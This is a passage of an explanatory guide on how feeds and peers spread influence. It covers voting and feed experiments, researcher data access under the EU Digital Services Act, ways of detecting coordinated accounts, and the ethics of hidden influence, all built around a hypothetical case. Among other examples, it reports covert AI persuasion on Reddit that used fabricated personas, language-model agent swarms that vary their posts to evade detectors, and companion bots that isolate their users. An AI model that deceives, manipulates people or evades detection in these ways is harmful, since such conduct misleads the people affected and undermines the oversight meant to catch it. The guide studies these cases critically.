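For the 2012 presidential election, Jones and colleagues randomised the banner and the feed stories separately and matched 15 million users to voting records. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, those assigned both were 0.24 percentage points more likely to vote than those assigned neither. Neither the banner nor the stories had a clear effect alone. Each close friend assigned the banner raised a person's turnout by about 0.10 percentage points, but a close friend assigned the stories made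 no measurable difference. Using the same kind of multiplication as before, the researchers estimate 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

So the spillover seems to start with the banner, but the second experiment does not show how it reached other people. A friend who saw the banner might have pressed the button, which would have put a story in the person's feed, or might have mentioned the election at work. Bond and colleagues thought it plausible that face-to-face conversations accounted for at least some of the 2010 effect.

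In the 2012 experiment, some people assigned the banner got a phone notification that led them to open Facebook when they otherwise would not have. Comparing only the people who logged in would have undone the randomisation, so Jones and colleagues analysed everyone they had matched, whether or not they logged in, and accepted a smaller and noisier estimate.

### Seven weeks on X's feed

Researchers can also experiment on a service without the company's help. X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

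People who started on the chronological feed and switched to the ranked one became more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. On a combined measure, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Their party allegiance and feelings towards the other party did not change. For people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable political effect.

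The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Switching the ranked feed on led people to follow more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations), especially conservative activists, but switching it off did not lead people to unfollow such accounts. Among participants who let a browser extension record their feeds, those who had switched to the ranked feed would still have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts if they had gone back to the chronological feed. A service that tests an algorithm by removing it for a few weeks may therefore find no effect, because the algorithm has already changed whom people follow.

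The evidence that these new ties last is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the final survey, from 2,387 people, and did not check months later whether people still followed the accounts they had added. They infer persistence mainly from people who left the ranked feed but kept following much the same accounts. Unlike the people they are compared with, these people had not chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, so the two groups may also differ in ways the study did not measure.

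For someone investigating Carla's case, the main limit is that Gauthier and colleagues treated individuals and surveyed only those individuals, not their friends or family. If Ana followed an activist and repeated his arguments to Ben, they would have measured the change in Ana but not any change in Ben. They also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so the study does not show what would happen if everyone's feed on X changed at once.

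A follow-up could ask each participant to name a friend before the experiment, then survey those friends. Ben moved two-sevenths as far as Ana in the three-person calculation. If the friends of X users responded in that proportion, their shift would be about 0.034 standard deviations, and the study would need more than 13,000 friends in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is several times the size of the original experiment, but a large survey company could run it.

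### Checking a reported result

- **Whose outcomes did the researchers measure?** If they measured only the people they treated, the result says nothing about those people's friends.
- **How many friends of the untreated people had the treatment?** If the share was about the same as for treated people, any influence between friends has cancelled out of the comparison.
- **Which treatments of others does the analysis count?** If it counts only immediate friends, ask whether the "unexposed" group includes people like Carla.
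- **Does it allow for the number of friends people have?** Without weights or a similar adjustment, an apparent effect of exposure may be an effect of popularity.
- **When did the researchers record the ties, and whom did they leave out?** They should have fixed both the friend list and the sample before the treatment could change either.
- **What did the significance test reshuffle?** A test for spillover should leave each focal person's own treatment alone, or account for its effect in some other way.
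- **How far is the headline figure from anything the experiment produced?** A total for a whole country may rest on one missing friend in ten, or on a 1 per cent change in comments.
- **If the result is zero, how small an effect could the experiment have detected?** Compare that with the calculated effect on peers, not with the effect on the people treated.

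## Looking for it from outside the platform

A company can randomise its own feed and read its own logs. Researchers, journalists and regulators usually can't, so they have to work with partial evidence. That evidence may support any of three findings, and people often mistake one for another:

- A coordinated actor exists, such as a group of accounts that one organisation runs.
- People saw what that actor posted.
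- People changed because they saw it.

In 2016, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency ran a covert campaign on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study that found 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

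Observers outside a platform can sometimes see a change in people's behaviour but not what caused it. Forskning.no's *Advarer mot påvirkning fra ondsinnede KI-svermer* (2026) describes how villagers in Peru seized eight technicians in 2020 and demanded the removal of telephone masts. The villagers had hinted that 5G was spreading covid, a theory then popular on social media. But from the kidnapping alone, an observer can't tell which posts, if any, the villagers had seen, or whether anyone had coordinated those posts.

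Carla's case also starts with a change in opinion. She has softened towards the car ban, but nobody outside the company knows what Ana's feed showed. The suspected cause is a ranking system, so a search for fake accounts could find nothing even if Ana's feed did influence Carla.

### Asking for the platform's records

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 gives researchers a legal way to get a platform's records, which could include logs of what Ana's feed showed. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026.

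Article 40 of the act gives researchers two ways to request data. Those who want public data, such as posts that anyone can read, apply directly to the company. Those who want data that only the company holds need a national regulator's approval first. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually makes the final decision because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. If it approves, it requests the data from the company on the researchers' behalf.

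Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for this second procedure. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They may request only the data and time periods they need. Their project must help people understand a "systemic risk" in the EU and measures against it, and they must publish the results free of charge.

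Public posts may reveal accounts that act together, but they do not show who saw the posts. Researchers need the second procedure to find that out. It might also give them the results of experiments that a company has already run on its own users, which researchers asked for while the Commission was drafting the rules.

The second procedure has produced no data so far. It opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators had approved none by 16 September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), which cites a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

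In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the rejections. Their team wanted to know whether paid political content on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair advantage in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Among other things, they asked for records of videos people reshared outside the app, which could have shown content passing from person to person. They applied on the day the portal opened and received the rejection nearly four months later.

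The application did not meet five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because it sent documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They accept that access to such sensitive data should be hard to get.

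Someone investigating Carla's case would face further obstacles. The affiliation rule excludes most journalists, and even complete logs would contain nothing about Carla. A parking dispute in one town may not count as a systemic risk, though an application to study how a feed treats local politics across many towns might qualify.

Regulators have stronger powers. The Commission can demand information, require a company to explain its algorithms and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It has fined X for several breaches, including its handling of researchers' access to public data. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* puts the fine at €120 million.

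Journalists can start with the risk assessments and outside audits that the Digital Services Act requires large services to publish. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of these documents that an AI assistant can search and cite by page. The reports may show what a company knows about its recommender, but not what the recommender showed a particular person.

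Elsewhere, access to platform data has mostly shrunk. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter (now X) withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024.

### Working with users instead

Users can supply some of the data themselves. In a *data donation*, they download the file a service keeps on them and give it to researchers, or install software that records their feed as they read. The downloaded file may list what they posted and liked but not what they only saw, so a recording is better evidence of exposure.

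Volunteers may differ from other users, and donations from unconnected volunteers are of little use for studying influence between friends. If 2 per cent of users donate data at random, both people donate in only 0.04 per cent of friendships (0.02 × 0.02). Asking each volunteer to bring a friend or relative is much more efficient. Ben's consent matters in any case, because Ana's file may contain what he wrote to her.

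*Test accounts* show how a system responds to behaviour. A researcher might open 40 new accounts, have half of them click on posts about the car ban, and compare what the service recommends to each half. Tomlein and colleagues audited YouTube in a similar way in 2021. Their programmed accounts watched videos that promoted misinformation, then videos that debunked it. The recommendations could recover after the debunking videos, though the results varied by topic.

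Researchers control everything a test account does, so they can attribute a difference in recommendations to its clicks. But the account has no real friends and no real person's history, so researchers can't use it to find out which of Ben's posts the service hid from Ana. They can use it to learn what the system *would* show someone who behaved in a certain way, but they still need donated data or logs to learn whether anyone saw that content.

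Outsiders can get evidence of change by running an experiment with a browser extension. The service sends Ana her feed as usual, and the extension reorders the posts before they appear on her screen. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind, run with 1,256 consenting users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, the extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale in each case.

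The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds the company offered, whereas a browser extension can test an order no company has tried. But an extension reaches only people who use the service in a browser, and it can rearrange only the posts the service sends. It also tests the researchers' ordering rather than the company's. If moving posts about the car ban up the feed changes opinions, that shows such an ordering could have influenced Ana, but not that the company ever used it in her feed.

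### Inferring the recommender from people's ties

Even if nobody can observe the recommendations, their effects may reveal something about the recommender. *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations* (Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to infer this from the ties that people formed.

Suppose one of two recommenders showed Ana ten of the 100 people she could connect with, and only the first would have included Dev. If people are five times as likely to connect with someone they have been shown, and Ana connects with Dev, that tie favours the first recommender by 5 to 1. Suppose also that, of 20 such ties across the network, 12 match only the first recommender's suggestions and 8 match only the second's. If the ties are independent, the four extra matches favour the first by 5⁴, or 625 to 1.

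Guidotti and colleagues compare candidate recommenders instead of assuming a figure like the five. For each candidate, they simulate what it would have shown everyone, which they call an "infosphere". They then train a graph neural network (a model that learns from the connections in a network) to predict people's next ties from their past behaviour and that infosphere. The candidate whose model makes the smallest error on data not used in training is the best explanation.

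Researchers need data where they know which recommender was running to test such a method, and few such datasets exist. Guidotti and colleagues therefore made their own from DBLP, a database of more than 5 million computer science papers. They treated co-authorship as the social tie, trained a model of how authors choose collaborators, and used it to simulate the ties authors would have formed in 2020 under a known recommender.

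They give detailed results for one recommender, LightGCN. The model that assumed LightGCN had an average error of 0.090, against 0.145 for the closest rival recommender and 0.428 for a model with no recommender. The method therefore identified the correct recommender, and it easily detected that some recommender was in use. Distinguishing between similar recommenders was harder. The LightGCN model's error varied between test rounds with a standard deviation of 0.058, about as large as the gap between its average error and the closest rival's.

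The test was also easier than a real investigation. The true recommender was among the candidates, but a commercial service's recommender may resemble none of them, and the method would still pick one. The simulated authors also responded to recommendations as the researchers' own model specified. Real people often befriend their friends' friends without prompting, which could look like the effect of a recommender that suggests such connections. Even a correct answer would identify only the recommender, not what Ana saw or whether it changed her.

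### Finding accounts that act together

Artificial accounts are easier to study from outside because they have to post in public to have any effect. Investigators look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. They choose one kind of behaviour to compare, such as the minute of each post, the wording, the links shared or the accounts followed, and measure how closely each pair of accounts matches. They then connect the pairs that match unusually closely and examine the resulting clusters.

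The difficult part is deciding what counts as unusual. Two unconnected people who each post 20 times in a 30-day month, at random minutes, will share a minute 0.009 times on average (20 × 20 / 43,200). But 10,000 such accounts form nearly 50 million pairs, so chance alone would produce about 460,000 matches. One shared minute is therefore worthless as evidence, but the same pair would almost never share five by chance.

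But ordinary people also post at similar times, because many post in the evening and react to the same news. If the council announces its decision at 7 pm, hundreds of residents may post within minutes, many with the same link. This is the problem of shared surroundings again, and a similar remedy is to compare the suspicious accounts with those of ordinary people who were following the same event.

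Combining traces helps rule out coincidence. Neighbours who read the same article may share its link at the same time, but they are unlikely to have also opened their accounts on the same day or to follow the same 300 strangers. Real campaigners are harder to rule out because they do coordinate. Members of Ben's cycling club, for example, have every right to agree to post the same text on Friday evening. A match in timing, content and ties can show that accounts work together, but not that software runs them or that anyone is hiding who they are.

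### Groups of language-model agents

Older networks of automated accounts were often detectable because they repeated the same text on a fixed schedule. Schroeder and colleagues argue that "malicious AI swarms" will be much harder to find. They define these as groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

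Each of the usual signals becomes weaker. Agents that write their own posts need not share any wording, and their posting times can be as irregular as people's. Agents that spend months in a community may gain real followers there, so their ties look less like a separate cluster. Real people may also pass on material that a campaign wrote, as *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out. If Ben repeats an agent's argument to Carla, the campaign has reached her through an authentic account that no detector should flag.

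Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional, and they expect some trends to limit them, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. Their argument is mainly about the first finding, and it rests on what agents can do rather than on a test of detectors against a swarm. A swarm that escapes detection may still persuade few people, as the small effect of eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion suggests. But that chatbot acted alone, whereas a swarm could imitate the agreement of many peers, which matters more in a complex contagion.

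A simulation from the University of Southern California gives some reason to think that detection will remain possible. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes how Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and colleagues put 50 agents on an imitation of X and assigned ten of them to promote a fictitious candidate. When the researchers told these ten only who their teammates were, the agents coordinated almost as closely as when they held strategy sessions and voted on a plan. They shared one another's posts, converged on the same arguments and reused whatever had worked.

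The researchers argue that this joint behaviour is detectable even when each post looks natural. That is plausible, because agents with a common goal have to push in the same direction somehow. But the agents' task was to promote a candidate, not to avoid detection, so the simulation does not show how well a detector would work against an opponent that adapts to it. Schroeder and colleagues expect such adaptation. They think detection cannot stop every campaign and should aim to make campaigns costlier and riskier to run.

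### How many flagged accounts are human

Operators made up a fifth of the accounts in that simulation. Their share on a real platform may be far smaller, which would greatly change what a detector's result means.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of artificial accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of people. If 1 per cent of 100,000 accounts are artificial, it flags 950 of the 1,000 artificial accounts and 990 of the 99,000 people. About half of the flagged accounts therefore belong to people, even though the detector classifies about 99 per cent of all accounts correctly.

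| Artificial accounts per 100,000 | Artificial accounts flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 91% |

If agents learned to evade the detector and it caught only half of them, the human share in the middle row would rise to 66 per cent. A journalist who published the list of flagged accounts would falsely accuse hundreds of real people. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can also use false accusations of being a bot to discredit someone.

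A second check with the same accuracy can help a lot if it makes its mistakes independently, since about 903 artificial accounts and only 10 people would fail both. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged are those who really do act together, such as Ben's cycling club. If the second check also flagged half of the people the first one wrongly flagged, 35 per cent of the accounts that failed both would be human. A useful second check therefore relies on a different kind of evidence, such as payment records or an interview with the account owner.

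Investigators can estimate the *number* of artificial accounts better than they can identify them. The detector in the example flags 1.94 per cent of all accounts. Subtracting the 1 per cent that it would flag if everyone were human, and dividing by the difference between its two rates, gives

(1.94 − 1) / (95 − 1) = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

The estimate depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the detector actually flags 1.5 per cent of people by mistake, the same result implies that only 0.47 per cent of accounts are artificial. To measure the detector's error rates, researchers need accounts they already know to be human or artificial. Lists of accounts that platforms have removed are a poor source, because they include only the accounts that somebody caught.

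### Simulating a campaign

In a simulation, researchers know which accounts are artificial because they created them. Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors this way, and several of them helped to build IO Factory, which simulates influence campaigns on an artificial social network. ("IO" stands for information operations.)

IO Factory has simulated "civilians", who read and post, and "operators", who work for the campaign. It records every step from an operator's post to a possible change in a civilian. If a civilian comes across a post that meets the study's criteria, the program logs an exposure. A language model then judges how relevant and persuasive the post is, and a fixed rule changes the civilian's belief on a scale from 0 to 10. The change is a product of seven numbers:

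persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's responsiveness × repetition × rate of change × direction × the judge's confidence.

For a new post with persuasiveness 0.5, trust 0.6, responsiveness 1, rate 0.1 and confidence 0.8, the civilian's belief moves by 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.024. The repetition factor is 1 for a new post and shrinks if the civilian sees the same post again.

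Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign 13 times with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and again without the operators. Compared with the runs without operators, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points, trust in Russia rose by 0.130 and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. Each result had a p-value below 0.001.

Olejnik and colleagues say plainly that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. The simulated civilians moved according to a rule, at a rate the researchers had set, and doubling that rate would double the effect of each post. The low p-values show that the program gives similar results each time it runs, not that the rule is right. One language model, Gemma 4 31B, both wrote the campaign's posts and judged how persuasive they were.

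The exposure records are more useful than the belief scores. They could show which civilians saw the campaign's posts directly and which saw them only through other civilians, while the reported totals combine the two groups. A researcher could also hide the operators' identities, run a detector on the public posts and count its mistakes. The detector's error rates might differ on real accounts, because the simulated civilians are also language models, and people may be easier or harder to distinguish from the operators.

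## Judging whether the influence is acceptable

Even if the logs and a good experiment show that the feed softened Carla's opposition to the car ban, they don't show that anyone wronged her. People change each other's minds all the time, often with ideas from a newspaper, a teacher or an advertiser. Anyone who objects to this influence has to explain why reaching Carla through her brother is worse than persuading her directly. They might argue that she never consented, that the influence was hidden from her, or that it made use of her relationships.

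### Consent

1. Nobody should expose a person to a system's influence unless that person has agreed to it or can refuse it.
2. Ana accepted the service's terms and can close her account. Carla accepted nothing, and could escape the influence only by avoiding her brother.
3. So the service wrongs Carla in a way that it does not wrong Ana.

The best argument against requiring agreement from everyone affected is that it would rule out most teaching and public health work. Pupils who learn to check sources go home and correct their parents. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a media campaign against smoking, which may affect everyone in a town and even people travelling through. The large Honduran health trial relied on advice reaching households that nobody visited. If each of those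 households could have vetoed the visits, families who wanted them might not have received them.

This reply shows that consent is not required in every case, but it is still true that the harder it is for people to refuse, the less risk anyone should impose on them. Advice about treating diarrhoea easily satisfies this weaker principle. The cash transfers in Kenya are more troubling, because they made neighbours who received no money worse off.

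Ana also agreed to less than the argument implies. She accepted the service's terms, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let it bias her view of local politics. Her main advantage over Carla is that she can leave the service.

### Concealment

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Someone who persuades you offers reasons or incentives you can weigh. Someone who coerces you leaves you no acceptable alternative, but you know what is happening. A manipulator keeps you unaware of the influence or undermines assumptions you can usually rely on.

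One of their examples works through friends. You plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends secretly arrange to share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. Your friends have manipulated you, even though you made what you yourself consider the better choice. Applied to Carla, the argument runs as follows:

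1. People judge a claim partly by its source. They discount an advertisement because they know the advertiser wants something, and they are less guarded with a friend.
2. Carla hears about the car ban from Ben, so she gives it the scrutiny she gives her brother, not the scrutiny she would give a company.
3. An influence that escapes scrutiny because people cannot see its source is hidden, and hidden influence is manipulative.

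However, Ben judges what Ana tells him, drops the arguments he finds weak and adds what he knows about his sister's drive to work. Carla can also question him, which she cannot do with an advertisement. The argument she hears may be better than the one the feed promoted.

But Ben can judge only what reaches him. If the feed hid shopkeepers' objections from Ana, he cannot put them back. He also may not know that Carla's other friends got their views from the same feed. Suppose Carla has no opinion on whether the ban would reduce traffic, and three friends, each right 60 per cent of the time on such questions, all tell her it would. If they reached that view independently, she should be 77 per cent confident in it. If they all took it from one feed that is right 60 per cent of the time, she should be only 60 per cent confident. She will therefore be too confident if she treats their views as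 independent, even though all three were honest with her. Ben's good judgment does not solve this problem, which is specific to influence through ties.

Susser and colleagues narrow the argument by requiring that someone intend the influence to be hidden. They also say that manipulation has occurred only if it worked. Because that is hard to establish, they concentrate on *manipulative practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Such a practice must be hidden. It need not exploit weaknesses in how people decide or target particular people, but these features make it more worrying. An investigator can therefore judge a practice without proving what it did to Carla.

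Some philosophers think manipulation can be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues answer that people who know someone is using guilt to influence them can take that into account, so the decision is still their own.

### The use of relationships

1. Friendship is valuable partly because friends deal with each other for their own reasons.
2. The system uses the tie between Ana and Ben for an end that neither chose, such as keeping people on a service or winning a vote.
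3. Using a friendship this way wrongs both friends, even if neither ends up with a false belief.

Whether this is right depends on the goal and on whether the people who carry the message know that goal. The seeds in the smaller Honduran study knew what the organisers wanted to spread, and they could have chosen not to use their tickets. People also use friendships openly when they ask friends to sponsor a charity run, and few friends feel wronged. If Ana knows that the health service hopes she will mention a vaccine, and she mentions it because she agrees, she has adopted the goal as her own.

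But Ana's knowledge does not by itself make the influence on Ben acceptable. If she earns a discount for every friend she recruits, he has good reason to want to know that before he takes her advice.

### Four cases

In each of the cases below, the person at the end of the chain has not agreed to anything, so lack of consent cannot distinguish the acceptable cases from the others.

**A vaccination campaign.** A town's health service asks residents whose advice they trust, then invites the people named most often to get vaccinated early and tell others. Their friends can turn down the vaccine, and talking about it carries little risk. If the service publishes its plan and the invited people say who approached them, the service hides nothing, and the people passing on its message know that it is using their friendships.

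Suppose the service finds well-connected people in phone records, tells them nothing, and sends them stories chosen to get them talking. This closely resembles the secretly shared articles about alcohol. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified, but they count it as a harm to weigh against the benefits. Before choosing the covert plan, the service would need good evidence that the open one does not work.

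**A feed tuned only for attention.** Nobody at the company cares what Carla thinks of the car ban. Because Susser and colleagues require intent, the feed does not manipulate her on their account, though the company may manipulate Ana if it exploits her weaknesses to keep her scrolling. (On a rival view, which defines manipulation as careless influence, the feed is a better candidate.)

The effect on Carla is more like smoke from a factory whose products she never buys. An owner who has measured the smoke and carries on has much less excuse than one who could not have known about it. A reviewer should also hold it against a company if it never checked for effects on people who don't use its service, since otherwise companies would be rewarded for ignorance.

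**A covert political network of artificial accounts.** All three objections apply here, and the replies are much weaker. Unlike Ben, the accounts do not pass on a considered opinion, so their agreement gives Carla no evidence about the ban. Accurate posts would not excuse the campaign. Susser and colleagues point out that manipulators can use the truth, and can exploit what a person's friends believe. Failure would not excuse the campaign either, since one that persuades nobody is still a manipulative practice. Susser and colleagues also want less interference with political decisions than with shopping decisions, because deciding for oneself matters more in politics.

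**A companion that changes how its user treats a spouse.** Ana talks to an AI companion about quarrels with her husband and becomes colder towards him. He never agreed to these conversations, but people can't veto what their spouses discuss with a friend or a therapist either.

Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if its user or someone else ends up worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. This test is useful but incomplete. It would count a companion as harmful for helping a woman leave a violent husband if he ended up worse off, though few people would object to that help. The companion's purpose matters too. Knox and colleagues describe a companion that jealously discourages its user from spending time with other people. If the user is married and the makers tolerate this behavior because it keeps her talking, they are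 damaging the marriage for a purpose neither spouse chose, and the husband may never learn why his wife withdrew.

A companion whose flattery makes Ana less willing to apologise to her husband after a quarrel is a milder case. Much of the objection would not apply if the companion asked her how he saw the quarrel.

### The dispute over Facebook's emotion study

Public disputes about this kind of influence have focused on consent, mostly that of people whom researchers influenced directly. In their 2014 paper on emotional posts, Kramer and colleagues wrote that their experiment was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, and that all users had given informed consent by accepting the policy when they joined. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* says the two main objections were that participants had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms and that nobody outside had carried out a meaningful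 ethical review.

American research institutions follow a federal policy called the Common Rule, which in most cases calls for informed consent and a chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow it for the study. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the study was outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

In an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch reprinted, the journal accepted both points and said its editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. But the journal still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of consent and opting out. A Hastings Center commentary noted that federal guidance expects at least one institution to take responsibility for review, and found no evidence that any other board had done so.

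Some scholars defended the study. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer, who thought such research acceptable and wanted more of it, and Recuber, who opposed it. One argument for the study is that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw without asking their permission, but this may only show that the ordinary feed also needs justifying. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (Straub and Burton, 2025) says that ethics boards are right not to treat acceptance of a platform's terms as informed consent to an experiment.

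Both main objections to Facebook's experiment concern the people whose feeds it changed. If moods spread from person to person, the experiment also affected friends who read those people's posts. A consent form for participants would not have covered these friends, and stronger contagion would mean that more people were affected without consent.

### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

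Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They told neither the members nor the moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released.

Language models produced 16 possible replies to each post, a model ranked them, and the top-ranked reply went online after a random delay. Some replies were personalised using another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the supposed writer claimed an identity in 43 per cent of the comments. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts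 on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The university called the risks minimal and the findings important, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask first, but could not accept people manipulating members without permission. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

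The researchers then decided not to publish. An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand, but Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow its recommendations. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments were not legally binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The committee has since promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before experiments begin.

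The claim that disclosure was unfeasible is only partly convincing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, participants agreed in advance that they might see persuasive information, and the chatbot still argued covertly. That approach would not work unchanged on a public forum, where nobody has signed up for a study. But the Zurich team could have asked the moderators without alerting the members. The moderators might have refused, but that was a reason to ask them.

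Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, sets out a useful test in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Researchers may sometimes proceed without consent if:

- the risk is no greater than in daily life;
- no other method would answer the question;
- the knowledge is worth having;
- they tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

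Hurst would also require the moderators' permission, much as a study in a school needs the administration's. She thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably broke the condition on risk, but admits that she might not have foreseen that if she had been on the committee.

The harm also reached people who never received an AI reply. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that labelling AI comments would be enough, because a label does not show how the system makes itself seem credible.

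### What research ethics says about bystanders

In *Risk to bystanders in clinical trials*, Eyal (2019) uses "bystanders" for people who take no part in a study but may be affected by it. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* reports that some major sources of official guidance give bystanders little or no consideration, while others protect them more than they protect participants.

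Cluster trials offer the closest precedent. Under the Ottawa Statement, the guidance by Weijer and colleagues, someone is a participant if researchers:

- intend that person to receive the intervention;
- directly manipulate that person's environment;
- interact with that person to collect data about them;
- obtain identifiable private information in order to collect data about them.

Meeting any one of these is enough. Someone who meets none is not a participant, so the rules on consent do not apply.

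If a service changes Ana's feed and Ana talks to Ben, who talks to Carla, Carla is probably not a research participant. She becomes one if researchers survey her afterwards. She may therefore sign a consent form for a ten-minute survey without having had any say in the weeks of influence before it. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* describes a similar practice in cluster trials, where researchers commonly get consent for collecting data but not for exposure to the intervention.

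The line is drawn there for a practical reason: nobody can list everyone a study might eventually affect. That reason is less convincing when the study is designed to measure influence on people like Carla, since reaching them is then part of the plan. The guidance may change in a forthcoming update. To inform that update, Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, identified 24 gaps, including three about who counts as a participant and four about consent.

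For those who do count, an ethics committee may waive consent only if the study would not be feasible without the waiver and poses no more than minimal risk. A mayor or head teacher cannot consent on behalf of individuals. But if a trial may substantially affect a group's interests, researchers should consult the group and get permission from anyone with the authority to speak for it.

Network studies raise a further problem because participants name other people. *Ethical Issues in HIV-related Social Network Research Involving Substance-Using Sexual Minorities* calls those people "secondary subjects". It cites advice to presume that they are human subjects with a claim to protection, but not to let this stop worthwhile research. Many ethics boards waive the requirement for secondary subjects' consent when the risk is low and asking everyone isn't feasible. People who decline to take part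 may still appear in the data because their friends can name them. *Introducing SoNHR*, a set of reporting guidelines for network research on health, recommends telling people this when they decline.

A well-intended intervention can still harm bystanders. Straub and Burton describe an experiment that publicly corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had posted links to false political news. Those users then shared more low-quality, partisan and toxic content, which their followers could see. Straub and Burton suggest introducing such interventions in stages, setting rules for stopping early, and asking randomly selected users to review proposals. Choosing only users would leave out Carla, so the reviewers should include people without accounts.

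### Questions for a reviewer

These questions apply to a company's new feature as well as to a researcher's experiment.

1. Whom could this affect besides the people who agreed to it, and how large could the effect on them be?
2. Could those people refuse without giving up a friendship or leaving a community?
3. Do the people who pass the influence on know who started it and why, and would they still pass it on if they did?
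4. If the plan depends on secrecy, what exactly must stay secret, and from whom? Could people agree in advance to a general description?
5. Does it exploit grief, loneliness, a quarrel or some other weakness, or use personal data to find people who have one?
6. Will several people seem to agree independently when they are all repeating one source?
7. Who can speak for the community, and have they given permission?
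8. What result would stop the project, and is anyone checking for it among people who don't use the system?
9. How will people learn about it afterwards? They can withdraw their data, but nobody can withdraw the influence.

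## Limiting it by design and by law

If a reviewer decides that a feed's influence on Carla is unacceptable, measures can limit it at three points: the link from the system to the peer (what the feed shows Ana), the link from the peer to the focal person (what Ana and Ben pass on), or the prediction loop, in which the service learns from people it has already influenced. Most controls that services offer act on what the feed shows a user, and they work only if that user turns them on.

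### Why opting out is not enough

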